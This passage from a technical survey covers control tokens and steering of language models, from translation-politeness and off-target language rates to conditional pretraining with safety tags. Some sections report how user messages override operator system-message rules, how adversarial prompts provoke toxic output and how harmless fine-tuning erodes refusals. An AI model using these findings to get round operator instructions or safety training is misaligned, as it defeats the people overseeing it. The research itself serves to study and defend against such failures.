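4. A control token changes the scores but leaves them finite.

Plain sampling can therefore produce any text up to the length limit, whatever the label. Unless the checker accepts every text, some possible outputs fail, so the absolute claim is false.

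One might hope that training could drive a score all the way to minus infinity. Kim and colleagues consider a model that must never write the word "bad". Someone could generate a large number of texts, delete those with the word in them, and fine-tune the model on the rest. The model would then write "bad" less often, but the probability would never reach zero, because each training step changes the scores by a finite amount. They point out that the same holds for PPO and DPO, two common methods of training on preferences. (A computer may round an extremely small probability down to zero, but it does this to any token with a low enough score, good or bad.)

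A probability can be positive and still too small to matter in practice. If *Ruf* scores 20 points below *Rufen* at a temperature of 1, its probability is at most about two in a billion, which a film translator can ignore. But this is a numerical claim rather than an absolute one, and the softmax doesn't provide the number. Tiny probabilities for individual failing texts can also add up to a much larger failure rate. Keskar and colleagues gave CTRL a vocabulary of roughly 250,000 tokens, which allows about $10^{54}$ different texts of ten tokens. If each of them failed and had a probability of only $10^{-56}$, their combined probability would still be 1%.

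Practitioners also usually truncate the list of candidate tokens before sampling. *Nucleus sampling*, for example, keeps just enough of the top tokens for their combined probability to pass a threshold, and sets the probability of the rest to zero. When *Rufen* has a probability of 0.96 and *Ruf* 0.03, a threshold of 0.95 keeps only *Rufen*, so the familiar form becomes impossible. But truncation selects tokens by rank, regardless of politeness. If the model gives *Ruf* 0.96 despite the polite token, the same threshold removes *Rufen* and makes the failure certain.

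Greedy decoding removes the randomness altogether. Keskar and colleagues illustrate its appeal with a question about the capital of Australia. A good model gives Canberra the highest probability but leaves some for Melbourne and Sydney, so sampling will sometimes return a wrong answer that greedy decoding would avoid. They add that greedy decoding works only if the model has learned a reliable enough distribution.

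Greedy decoding can also fail every time on an input where sampling would rarely fail. Suppose one unacceptable first word has a probability of 4%, and 32 acceptable ones have 3% each. Sampling picks the unacceptable word once in 25 attempts on average. Greedy decoding always picks it, because it is the most likely word. The Pinsker bound applies to the model's own probabilities, so it doesn't cover the choices a greedy decoder makes from them.

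### Small risks over a long text

Some attributes can fail at any token, as when a single swear word spoils a text that should have none. If the chance of a breach at each token is $r$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one breach in $n$ tokens is

$$1 - (1-r)^n$$

If the risk of a breach is $r = 0.05\%$ per token, a text of 100 tokens has about a 5% chance of a breach. The chance rises to 39% at 1,000 tokens and 99% at 10,000. To keep the chance to 1% over 1,000 tokens, the risk per token would have to be about one in 100,000.

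It is reasonable to assume that breaches are independent when each token or sentence has a similar chance of a breach whatever came before it, as in a long list of unrelated subtitles, but not when one breach makes others more likely. A model that has addressed someone as *du* tends to keep doing so, because the familiar form is now part of the text it is continuing. If breaches come in runs of 20 tokens on average, a rate of 0.05% still means an average of half a breached token per 1,000-token text, but only one run per 40 texts, so at most 2.5% of texts contain a breach.

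The risk may also depend on the prompt. An overall rate of 0.05% per token could come from 1% of prompts having a rate of 5% per token and the rest having a rate of zero. Then only about 1% of texts would contain a breach, far fewer than 39%, but nearly every long answer to those prompts would contain one. However the tokens depend on one another, the chance of a breach somewhere in the text is at most the sum of the chances at each token, which is 50% in the 1,000-token example.

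### Properties of the whole text

The formula for accumulating risk doesn't fit attributes that belong to the text as a whole. A line of verse that must have 12 syllables doesn't go wrong at any single token, but early word choices can make the right ending hard to reach. To follow the correct conditional probabilities, the model would need to account for how likely each candidate next token is to lead to a text with the attribute.

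Calculating this probability by brute force is infeasible. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* gives the example of finding the probability that a text ends in "love", which means summing over every text that could come before it. With CTRL's vocabulary and 19 tokens before the last word, there are more than $10^{102}$ such texts.

There is probably no general shortcut either. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, show this even for a requirement as simple as an exact length. Their proof uses logical formulas such as "(A or not B) and (B or C)", where each letter is true or false. They construct a model that picks the truth values at random, one token per letter. If the values make the formula true, the model ends the text there. Otherwise, it adds one more token first. Of the eight ways to fill in A, B and C, four make this formula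 true, so half of the model's texts have the shorter length. Computing the probability of the shorter length therefore gives the number of solutions, and nobody knows an efficient way to count those for every such formula.

Other requirements are easy to meet. A user can make a text start with given words by putting them at the front and letting the model continue. Politeness is closer to this case, because a polite continuation is nearly always available and the model seldom has to plan far ahead to find one.

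Pachet and Roy connect their theorem with familiar near misses, such as a line one syllable too long or an approximate rhyme. The theorem is compatible with these errors, but that doesn't mean it explains them. It concerns the worst case over all possible models, including the artificial ones in the proof, and a real model might miss a twelve-syllable target because it counts syllables badly.

Their result also concerns a fixed model's exact conditional probabilities. Conditional training instead adjusts the network to produce the labelled texts directly, but Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) show in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* that this doesn't always avoid the difficulty. Suppose each training text consists of a formula followed by truth values that make it true. Such a text is quick to check. But once the formula is written, the network has to choose a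 value for the first variable, A. It has to determine whether any solution starts with A true in order to rule out "true" exactly when none does. A network that could always determine this could solve satisfiability, a famously hard problem.

Lin and colleagues conclude that no next-token model of reasonable size can give positive probability to all the correct texts and no others. They count a model's size as reasonable if its parameter count and computation per token grow no faster than some fixed power of the text's length. The conclusion rests on a widely held but unproved assumption of complexity theory, slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. The conclusion holds however much data and computation went into training, and such a model can't even approximate the right next-token probabilities to within a constant factor. The result doesn't establish how long a formula must be before a particular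 model fails, so a large model might well handle every formula that its users type.

Kim and colleagues prove a related theorem about filtering. Assuming P ≠ NP, there is a model and an efficient checker such that no efficient next-token model can reproduce the first model's outputs with those that fail the check removed. Neither theorem rules out a model that complies by producing only a narrow range of outputs, like the translator with only one polite sentence.

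The order of writing matters too. Cao and Vempala mention the prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A program can write such sentences by picking the primes first and multiplying them, but a next-token model has to write the product before the factors. It then has to factor the product, and cryptographers rely on this being hard for large enough numbers.

Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, work out which kinds of text an efficient procedure can generate from left to right. The procedure may pick the next token without being able to calculate its probability, so their model of generation is more general than Lin and colleagues'. The result depends on the difference between how uncertain the next token is and how uncertain it looks to any efficient observer. For example, if a text gives a product and then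 lists its factors in ascending order, the product completely determines the list, but the list still looks random to an efficient observer.

Arnon and colleagues prove that an efficient left-to-right procedure can achieve a small KL divergence from the data if and only if this difference, summed over the text, is small. For texts that contain large numbers and their factors, $K$ therefore stays large for every efficient next-token model, even if $e$ is zero and the training data are unlimited. More training can't make the Pinsker bound useful for such texts.

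A model that can insert tokens anywhere avoids this problem, because it can write the factors first and then put the product in front of them. Hidden reasoning has a similar effect. Lin and colleagues show that it greatly widens the range of texts a model can produce, provided that it comes before the visible text. The model can choose a solution in its hidden reasoning and then write a formula that the solution satisfies. If the user supplies the formula in the prompt, finding a solution is as hard as before.

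## How often does the output match the token, and what overrides it?

Training only loosely limits how often a control token fails, so researchers have to measure the actual rate. Sennrich and colleagues measured it for politeness by translating the same 2,000 English sentences several times with one trained network, changing only the token. The table includes BLEU, a score for how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

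| Token | Polite | Informal | Neutral | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 351 | 1,471 | 178 | 20.7 |
| Polite | 1,728 | 64 | 208 | 17.9 |
| Informal | 28 | 1,831 | 141 | 20.2 |
| Chosen to suit the human translation | 567 | 1,272 | 161 | 23.9 |

With the informal token, 92% of the translations were informal and only 1.4% were polite. The polite token failed more often, with 3.2% of its translations informal, but it also had to overcome the network's tendency to use *du* when it had no token. Among translations that address someone, the polite token raised the odds of a polite form from about 1:4 to 27:1, a factor of 113. The informal token multiplied the odds of an informal form by only 16. As with the blender reviews, the match rate depends on both the token and the starting odds.

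The polite token lowered BLEU by 2.8 points even though it worked as intended. The human translators had used informal forms in 1,047 sentences and polite ones in 524, so a translation that is polite throughout often differs from theirs. When Sennrich and colleagues chose the token to match the politeness of each human translation, BLEU rose to 23.9. Quality scores like BLEU therefore depend on whether the chosen token suits the human translation.

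The error rate also depends on the test sentences. In the random sample of subtitles, which includes sentences without "you", 38 of the 614 translations that addressed someone (6.2%) were informal even with the polite token on, compared with 3.6% in the first test. One possible reason is that English commands such as "Call me back" often contain no "you", and the ordinary German imperative is informal. All these counts come from the same rules that labelled the training data.

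Sennrich and colleagues found that the failures tended to occur where the English gave strong clues about politeness. "Give me the telephone!" became *Geben Sie mir das Telefon!* with the polite token, but "You foolish boy" became *Du dummer Junge* with either token and with none. People rarely call someone "boy" or "foolish" in polite speech, so little in the training data favored *Sie* there.

The English source can outweigh the token. If it makes the familiar form 1,000 times as likely as the polite one, multiplying the odds of politeness by 113 still leaves the familiar form about nine times as likely, and beam search will usually pick it. This is only a rough guide, because 113 is an average over very different sentences. The override arguably gave the better translation here, since a German speaker would hardly say *Sie* to a foolish boy, but someone who needs *Sie* in every line would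 still count it as a failure.

### Tokens for simpler sentences

A token can also change the output without setting the attribute it names. Martin, Villemonte de la Clergerie and colleagues (2019), in *Controllable Sentence Simplification*, trained networks to simplify sentences, using 296,402 pairs from the ordinary English Wikipedia and the Simple English one. They made four kinds of token, each of which gives the ratio between the simplified sentence and the original on one measure:

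- length in characters
- similarity to the original, based on the number of character edits between the two
- rarity of the words
- depth of the grammatical tree, which is larger when clauses are nested inside each other

The length token 0.8, for example, asks for a sentence 80% as long as the original.

To test whether each token changed its own attribute, Martin and colleagues trained one network per token and ran each on 2,000 sentences at ratios of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The similarity, rarity and grammar tokens mainly shortened the sentences. Cutting words makes a sentence less similar to the original, tends to remove rare words and simplifies the grammar, so shortening moved all three measures in the requested direction. Measuring only word rarity would therefore have made the rarity token appear to work as intended.

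They then trained the networks again with the length token added, and held it at 1.00 so that the output would stay as long as the original. The similarity token still had a clear effect on similarity, but the rarity and grammar tokens had weaker effects on their own attributes. In one example, setting the grammar token's ratio to 0.75 split a sentence about nature trails in two, and lowering it to 0.5 changed nothing further.

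The length token worked best. Output lengths were centred on the requested ratios, though single sentences matched only approximately. With the token set to a quarter of the original length, the network shortened a sentence about Debussy's *Nocturnes* to "Nocturnes is an orchestral composition", which is about 40% as long as the original.

Extreme settings also damaged the meaning. At a similarity of 0.25, the *Nocturnes* sentence turned into a claim about what Debussy wrote at 17, which the original didn't mention. At a rarity of 0.5, the output did use common words, but a sentence about the band Iron Maiden's first album became a statement that Iron Maiden is a city in Arkansas.

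A better benchmark score is weak evidence that a token controls its attribute. The rarity token raised SARI, a score that compares a simplification with the original and with human simplifications, by about 2.3 points, the largest gain from any single token. Yet it was one of the two weakest tokens at setting its own attribute.

### Target-language tokens

Output in the wrong language is easier to detect than output that isn't simple enough. A translation into a language the user didn't request is called an *off-target translation*. This is a particular problem for translation systems like the one Johnson and colleagues built, where a token names the target language and the user can request language pairs that never occurred in training.

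Chen, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Off-Target Problem of Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, trained a network to translate between English and ten other languages. They then had it translate directly between those ten languages, which gives 90 pairs it had not been trained on. On average, 29% of the translations were in the wrong language, and for Turkish to Gujarati 95% were. Of the wrong-language translations, 77% were in English and 15% were copies of the input.

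*Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (Yang, Lee and Tadepalli, 2024) measured 12 unseen pairs with a similar network. Six of the pairs appear below. Beam width is the number of partial translations that beam search keeps at each step.

| Pair | Off-target, width 5 | In English | In the source language | Off-target, width 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to Romanian | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
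| Czech to German | 12.3% | 8.5% | 3.6% | 22.0% |
| German to French | 23.1% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 41.4% |
| Gujarati to Turkish | 36.4% | 35.6% | 0.1% | 41.4% |
| French to German | 39.9% | 10.5% | 29.4% | 62.7% |
| Turkish to Gujarati | 73.7% | 73.3% | 0.2% | 78.7% |
| Average of all 12 | 22.9% | 15.0% | 6.8% | 31.3% |

The checker was a language detector with an error rate of about 0.8%, so the lowest figures partly reflect its own mistakes. The other figures are far too high for detector errors to explain. A user who knew only the average would also badly misjudge most of these pairs.

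### Why unseen pairs fail more

The training data do little to teach the network to follow the token on these pairs. Every French sentence in the data is paired with an English translation, so the English token in front of it adds no information and the network can ignore it. The network needs the token only when the input is English. It was never trained on a French sentence with a German token in front of it.

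An experiment by Chen and colleagues supports this. When they gave each language its own vocabulary in both the encoder, which reads the input, and the decoder, which writes the output, the off-target rate rose to 84%. They think the network learned to infer the output language from the input language and stopped using the token.

Separating the vocabularies only in the decoder instead cut the rate from 29% to 5%. When languages share many tokens, the decoder can write them without clearly representing which language it is writing. Chen and colleagues also plotted the encoder's output for French sentences with different target-language tokens. For many target languages, the points overlapped with each other and with those for English, so the decoder received only a weak signal of which language the user had requested. English was the target in half of the 20 training directions, which made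 it the most likely output when that signal was weak.

A shortage of training data explains some of the failures, such as Gujarati's poor results. But translations between two well-resourced languages went off target 27% of the time, compared with 21% for translations from a well-resourced language into a poorly resourced one. When Chen and colleagues gave the languages equal amounts of data, pairs with similar vocabularies still tended to fail more often. Fully separating the vocabularies in the decoder enlarged the network from 308 to 515 million parameters. Splitting only the most heavily shared tokens reduced the off-target rate to 8% without extra training computation.

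Beam search then makes the problem worse. Yang and colleagues followed it step by step and found that the network gave the first English word a low probability, as the token required, but that the rest of the English sentence was easy to predict once that word was in place. The English sentence can therefore be more probable overall than the German one. In an invented example, ten German words with a probability of 0.65 each have a combined probability of 1.3%, while an English sentence with a first word at 0.03 and nine more at 0.95 each has a combined probability of 1.9%.

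A more thorough search for the most probable text can lower compliance. A narrow beam tends to drop an English candidate whose first words have low probability, while a wide beam keeps it long enough to be selected. For a French sentence about having an excellent relationship, a beam width of 5 produced German and a width of 20 produced English. Yang and colleagues reduced the average off-target rate from 22.9% to 7.7% by adding a language detector's score to the ranking of candidates.

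### Wrong-language output in newer models

Today's general-purpose language models usually receive the target language in an ordinary instruction. *OLA* (2026) groups off-target translation with *language confusion*, the broader problem of models writing a whole response, a sentence or a single word in an undesired language. It concludes from earlier work that control over the output language remains imperfect.

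Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, measured wrong-language output for 13 model variants on 66,000 sentences in 22 language pairs. They tried three prompts. The bare one only named the two languages, the plain one asked for a translation, and the strict one also asked the model to output nothing else. These are some of the wrong-language rates:

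| Model | Bare | Plain | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 1.8% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31.8% | 31.8% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 15.2% | 8.1% | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.7% | 15.9% | 4.0% |
| T5Gemma | 25.4% | 19.4% | 14.2% |

With the strict prompt, eight of the 13 variants had rates below 1%, and the best, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp in chat mode, had a rate of 0.37%. These rates are much lower than those of the older translators, although many of these language pairs would have been common in the models' training data.

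Gemma's large change is hard to interpret because, with the first two prompts, at least 97% of its outputs contained explanations of the translation. An explanation in English can make the detector classify the whole output as English, so much of the 31.8% may be correct translations with unwanted commentary.

*How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) reports that heavy spelling and wording errors in the prompt itself reduced the share of outputs in the target language for every model and language pair it tested. TowerInstruct, a language model for translation, often failed to produce Ukrainian when asked to, even with an error-free prompt.

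Training a model specifically for translation doesn't prevent output in the wrong language either. *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation* (2025) found that LLaMAX failed to produce Turkish or Japanese for more than 99% of sentences. GemmaX2 had error rates above 70% for Japanese, Czech and Turkish, yet it achieved the best quality scores in the comparison, which the study computed after removing wrong-language outputs. Quality scores can miss the problem even without this filtering. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* notes that COMET, a widely used score, may rate a Russian translation highly when the user asked for Ukrainian.

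Models that nearly always choose the right language still sometimes insert characters from the wrong script. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched translations for such characters. They used sentences whose human translations contained no Latin letters, so any Latin letter in the output would probably be an error. Claude Sonnet 4 put Latin letters into 0.35% of its translations, Gemini 2.5 Pro into 0.50%, GPT-5 Chat into 0.67% and Qwen3-235B into 5.07%. Qwen3-235B also put Chinese or Japanese characters into 2.27% of them. Some of these cases may not be mistakes, since a translator might reasonably keep a foreign name in Latin letters where the human translator didn't. Newer models have since replaced all four.

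Part of the cause seems to be a built-in advantage for well-resourced languages. The network scores each token by taking the dot product of its current internal vector and the token's own vector, so a longer token vector can produce a higher score. Zhang and colleagues found that the longest 5% of token vectors in Qwen3-8B included 10.7% of its Chinese and Japanese tokens, but only 0.14% of its tokens for less-resourced languages. They add that vector length can't explain every slip, since models still confuse Chinese and English, which both have long vectors.

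When Qwen3-8B was about to slip into the wrong language, the wrong-language token was the most probable next token 57% of the time. Greedy decoding therefore lowered the rate of Chinese and Japanese slips only slightly, from 4.5% to 4.2%.

Such results also depend on how much of the output has to be right. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) counts a response as correct only if every line is in the requested language, so one stray line fails a long answer. Zhang and colleagues use a stricter measure, which fails a response for a single stray character.

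### When the context points the other way

In the cases so far, the source sentence, the training data or the words already written worked against the requested attribute. Other text in a prompt can do the same. Castillo and colleagues describe a model without a label input as a mixture that weights each possible label by its probability given the context. An instruction in the prompt is part of that context, so it works by shifting the weights, and other text in the prompt can shift them back.

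Take a chat model that starts with even odds between a formal and a casual conversation. The operator's instruction to write formally makes a formal conversation 50 times as likely, so the model gives it a probability of 98%. The user then writes three slangy messages, each four times as likely in a casual conversation as in a formal one. The odds are now 50 to 64, and the probability of a formal conversation has fallen to 44%. If a formal word comes next 95% of the time in formal conversations and 10% of the time in casual ones, its probability drops from 0.93 to 0.47. (All these numbers are invented.)

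The user didn't have to ask for a casual reply, since a long enough context can outweigh almost any fixed instruction. Real models don't carry out this exact calculation, and developers train them to give instructions extra weight, though how well that training works has to be measured by experiment.

### System messages against user messages

Chat software usually puts the operator's standing instructions in a *system message*, whose markers are meant to give it priority over the user's messages. Under OpenAI's published rules in 2024, its models were supposed to follow the developer's instructions if they conflicted with the user's.

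*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this priority works. It combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory requirements that a program can check, such as English against French, or at least ten sentences against fewer than five. The system message contained one requirement, and the user's message contained the other along with the task. Each pair was tested both ways round, which gave 1,200 tests, and each test also had a second version with longer, more natural wording.

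The table gives results for the short wording. The first column is the share of responses that met a requirement when it was the only one. The second is the share that met the system message's requirement when the user's message contradicted it. For the last two columns, Geng and colleagues labelled the requirements "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and stated in either the system message or the user's message which should take priority.

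| Model | No conflict | Conflict | Priority stated in system message | Priority stated in user message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 38.7% | 53.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 37.2% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 75.8% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 76.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 70.5% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 71.4% | 75.1% |

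Across both wordings and three ways of arranging the messages, average compliance under conflict ranged from 9.6% for Qwen to 45.8% for GPT-4o mini. High compliance without a conflict did not predict high compliance under conflict. Llama 3.1 70B was among the best models in the first case and among the worst in the second.

The last two columns suggest that the models could follow an explicit priority, but that placing an instruction in the system message did little by itself to give it priority. For all six models, stating the priority in the user's message worked better than stating it in the system message. This isn't a practical remedy, because an operator can't count on users to write that the operator's rules come first.

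Geng and colleagues also found that, whichever message contained the requirement, all six models tended to write in lowercase rather than capitals, give longer answers rather than ones with few sentences, and leave out the requested keywords rather than include them. An operator who asks for lowercase text could easily conclude that the system message works, when the model would have written in lowercase anyway.

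The models rarely pointed out the contradiction. Qwen did so in 0.1% of its responses and Llama 3.1 70B in 20.3%, the highest share. When GPT-4o pointed it out, it followed only the user's requirement in under 1% of those responses, though it met neither requirement in about half of them. Geng and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI training the model on which messages take priority.

All six models date from 2024, so these rates may not hold for current ones. The tests also covered only single exchanges with blunt contradictions. In ordinary use, a conflict might build gradually over a conversation, as in the slang example.

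### MANCELLE: a separate channel for control

Castillo and colleagues argue that such failures are hard to avoid when instructions and ordinary text reach the model through the same input. Their model, MANCELLE-3B, has a second input for control labels. A decoder reads and writes the text, while a separate encoder of the same depth and width reads only the labels. The decoder can use the encoder's output when choosing each token, but it sends nothing back, so the text can't alter how the encoder represents a label.

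The labels come from a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks another model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic or style. Castillo and colleagues started with 65,536 features, discarded those that were too rare, too common or hard to interpret, and combined many of the rest into the 844 groups. For each segment of a training document, the encoder receives some groups that are present and some that are absent, so it can learn requests to avoid something as well as to include it.

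The training loss has two parts. The main part is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, with the current segment's labels available. These labels describe text the decoder hasn't processed yet, so using them lowers the loss. The second part, with a tenth of the weight, trains the decoder to predict the next segment's labels. This lets the model run without steering, by feeding its own predictions to the encoder. To steer, the user blends those predictions with target labels at every segment. The target labels can come from example texts or a one-sentence description.

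Castillo and colleagues compared the model with several others of similar size:

- **Pythia-2.8B**, which had a similar amount of training. They steered it with prompts, with extra training for each concept and with two methods that add a vector to its internal activity.
- **Two further versions of Pythia**, which they trained on the same steered conversations as MANCELLE but with the request in the prompt, either as a sentence or as a list of labels.
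- **Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B**, two much stronger models, each with more than 20 times as much training text. They steered these with several methods too, including prompts and extra training for each concept.

A language model scored each response from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the requested concept, and also rated its fluency and how well it followed the instruction. Without opposition, MANCELLE steered about as strongly as prompting on the two stronger models, but its responses had lower overall quality. The Pythia version with a sentence in the prompt steered more strongly than MANCELLE.

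The differences appeared when the researchers added text that worked against the steering. In one such test, the models kept these shares of their original concept scores:

| Model and method | Share of score kept |
|---|---|
| MANCELLE, target from examples | 92% |
| MANCELLE, target from a description | 88% |
| Pythia trained on steered conversations, sentence in prompt | 85% |
| Pythia trained on steered conversations, labels in prompt | 73% |
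| Qwen2.5, prompt | 26% |
| SmolLM3, prompt | 19% |

These percentages are shares of an average score, so 92% doesn't mean that 92% of responses complied. Pythia has no separate encoder, yet it kept 85% after training on steered conversations. Such training may therefore account for much of the advantage over ordinary prompting.

The gap between the two approaches was wider on harder tests. In a second test with opposing text, MANCELLE lost 2 of 37 concepts with targets from examples and 1 of 33 with targets from descriptions. The two trained versions of Pythia lost 21 of 47 and 11 of 33. In a third test, where the opposing inputs didn't have to be real words, MANCELLE kept 81% of its score and the trained versions of Pythia kept 33% to 42%.

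A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the design. Castillo and colleagues trained a 412-million-parameter MANCELLE and a 399-million-parameter standard model on the same data. After the opposing inputs, the smaller MANCELLE scored between 1.25 and 1.50 for the requested concept, while the standard model scored at most 0.83 with its best method. The standard model lacked the encoder, so this comparison tests the encoder and the labels it reads together.

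Making the large model steerable weakened its other abilities. It scored 35% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 39% for Pythia and 57% for Qwen2.5. Castillo and colleagues attribute the small gap with Pythia to their training data, which the model went through nearly ten times. They estimate that labelling enough text to train in a single pass would take about half as much computation as the training itself.

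The separation is also incomplete, because the text can still affect the encoder indirectly through the model's own label predictions, which depend on the text and are fed into the encoder. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that someone might exploit this, though they expect it to require access to the model's internals. They found that changes made directly to the internals weakened MANCELLE's steering about as much as they weakened the other methods. Someone who can make such changes doesn't need the route from the text to the control signal that the separate encoder blocks.

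## Do tokens that mark text as good or bad keep harmful text out?

A language model trained on web pages learns to write insults and threats, because web pages contain them. A developer can delete such text before training, or keep it and use conditional training with harmlessness as the attribute. In that case, the developer puts a "bad" token in front of the harmful text and a "good" token in front of everything else, and then always generates with the "good" token.

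### Labelling instead of deleting

The main argument for labelling is that deletion wastes a lot of useful text. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on web text after removing documents that a classifier scored as toxic. Their strictest filter kept 22% of the documents. The resulting model predicted web text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size, and its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. A toxicity detector built on the model's internal activity also became slightly less accurate, which is a problem if the model has to recognise abuse in order to refuse it.

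The filter reduced toxicity. In 25 tries per harmless opening, the unfiltered model wrote at least one toxic continuation for 44% of openings, and the strictly filtered model did so for 17%.

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) argues for keeping undesirable text in the training data, because good data is scarce and less varied data can make a model less robust. With labels, the model can learn facts and language from a bad document without imitating it later.

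The case against labelling is that the model can still write harmful text. Predicting "bad" texts better lowers the training loss, so the model learns to write them well for anyone who can set the "bad" token. The "good" token also has to override whatever the prompt contains, and the blender reviews showed how a label can fail after a hostile opening.

### An early test with GPT-2

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) tested the idea in *RealToxicityPrompts* on the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They continued its training on about 150,000 web documents, each with a "toxic" or "non-toxic" token in front. They then put the "non-toxic" token before each of around 100,000 sentence openings from the web and sampled 25 short continuations per opening. They checked the continuations with Perspective, a commercial toxicity classifier.

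The table shows how often at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic:

| Method | No opening | Harmless openings | Toxic openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged GPT-2 | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| "Non-toxic" token | 26% | 44% | 84% |
| Ban on a list of offensive words | 27% | 43% | 81% |
| Further training on non-toxic text only | 9% | 23% | 59% |

The token made little difference, although this measure is strict. A model that wrote something toxic 2.6% of the time, whatever the opening, would score 48%.

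Further training on non-toxic text worked much better, but the comparison isn't quite even. That method used the least toxic 2% of a large collection, while the labelled documents were a random sample. Gehman and colleagues counted about 4% of the documents in GPT-2's original training data as toxic. At a similar rate, a sample of 150,000 documents would contain only about 6,500 toxic ones to learn the difference from.

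CTRL, which was trained with codes from the start, had a similar problem. With its Wikipedia code and no opening, it wrote clearly less toxic text than the other models in the study. When it had an opening to continue, most of that advantage disappeared, and its scores were 44% for harmless openings and 82% for toxic ones.

### Good and bad tokens throughout pretraining

Korbak and colleagues used the tokens from the start of training and labelled individual sentences or lines of code, which worked substantially better than labelling whole documents. They trained a separate model for each of three attributes: the absence of toxicity, the absence of personal data such as email addresses, and compliance with a Python style guide. Each model was the size of Gehman and colleagues' GPT-2 and was trained on 3.3 billion tokens.

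In the toxicity experiment, a sentence counted as good only if a classifier put its probability of being toxic at or below 0.056%. A sentence with a probability of 0.1% therefore got the same "bad" token as a real insult.

They compared conditional training with these alternatives:

- **Standard training** on all the text, without labels.
- **Filtering**, which drops documents with poor average scores.
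- **Unlikelihood training**, which lowers the probability of the words in bad sentences.
- **Two weighting methods** from reinforcement learning, which give sentences with better scores more influence on the loss.

Over 4,096 samples, the average toxicity score was 0.0141 with standard training and 0.0011 with conditional training. These scores are average classifier probabilities, not the share of samples that were toxic. The same classifier had labelled the training data, as in the politeness study.

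Filtering was the best or second-best method on each attribute. For personal data and code, though, it made the model's predictions differ most from those of GPT-3, a much larger model used as the reference for general ability. The weighting methods helped only slightly, and unlikelihood training worked well only for toxicity. Conditional training matched standard training on tests of language understanding but did worse on programming problems.

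The decoder also contributed to these results by blocking both the "good" and "bad" tokens after the initial "good" one in the toxicity and personal-data tests. This kind of training teaches the model to predict the tokens as well as the words, so without the block it could finish a harmless sentence, write a "bad" token and continue with something offensive. The block applies only to these tokens, so the model can still write any offensive word.

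Korbak and colleagues then had another language model write prompts designed to provoke bad output over ten rounds, using the more successful prompts from each round as examples for the next. The model with "good" and "bad" tokens remained up to ten times less toxic than the standard one. But its output was still getting worse in the tenth round, as was every other method's. Unlikelihood training was the most resistant to prompts meant to provoke toxicity.

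The tokens worked better when Korbak and colleagues introduced them earlier in training. The personal-data score was 0.0013 when the tokens were present throughout, 0.0018 when they were added for the second half, and 0.0023 when they were added for the last tenth. This may be another reason for the weak result with GPT-2, which saw the tokens only after its original training.

### Tags inside harmful text

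Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a model with 1.7 billion parameters in *Safety Pretraining*. They inserted a tag meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random positions in harmful passages, amounting to 5% of the length. Safe text never contained the tag, so they didn't need a "good" token.

Since a tag could appear anywhere in a harmful passage, the model learned to estimate at every point how likely one was to come next. The decoder uses that estimate as a warning. It runs a version of beam search that works as follows at each step:

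1. Extend each partial text with several likely next tokens.
2. Look up the probability that the unsafe tag would come next after each extension.
3. Discard the half of the candidates with the highest probability.
4. Keep the most likely texts among the rest.

Step 3 ranks the candidates against each other and has no fixed standard of safety. If all of them are harmful, half still survive.

To test the model, Maini and colleagues first trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. At that point even a model with ordinary pretraining complied with almost none of the harmful requests in their benchmarks. They then trained the models further on school mathematics problems, because harmless extra training is known to weaken refusals. The next table shows how many harmful requests succeeded after that:

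| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus careful rewrites of unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus texts explaining why things are harmful | 20.0% |
| The same plus unsafe tags | about 8% |

The model trained on the cleanest data did worst, and Maini and colleagues suggest this is because it had never learned how to respond to harmful material. The result supports keeping such material in some form, although most of the improvement came from rewriting it and adding new texts about it, before any tags were added.

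They also tried introducing the tags only during instruction training, which left the success rate at about 30%, and they conclude that tags must be present from the start. But that model had standard pretraining, so its natural comparison is the 38.8% in the first row. Early tags lowered the rate to 8% from 20%, which other changes to the data had already achieved. Early tags still look more effective, but those other changes account for part of the gap between 8% and 30%.

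A safer model may also refuse more harmless requests. Maini and colleagues tested 300 such requests on sensitive subjects and found no increase in refusals, though their introduction mentions a modest increase.

### Separate tokens for separate rules

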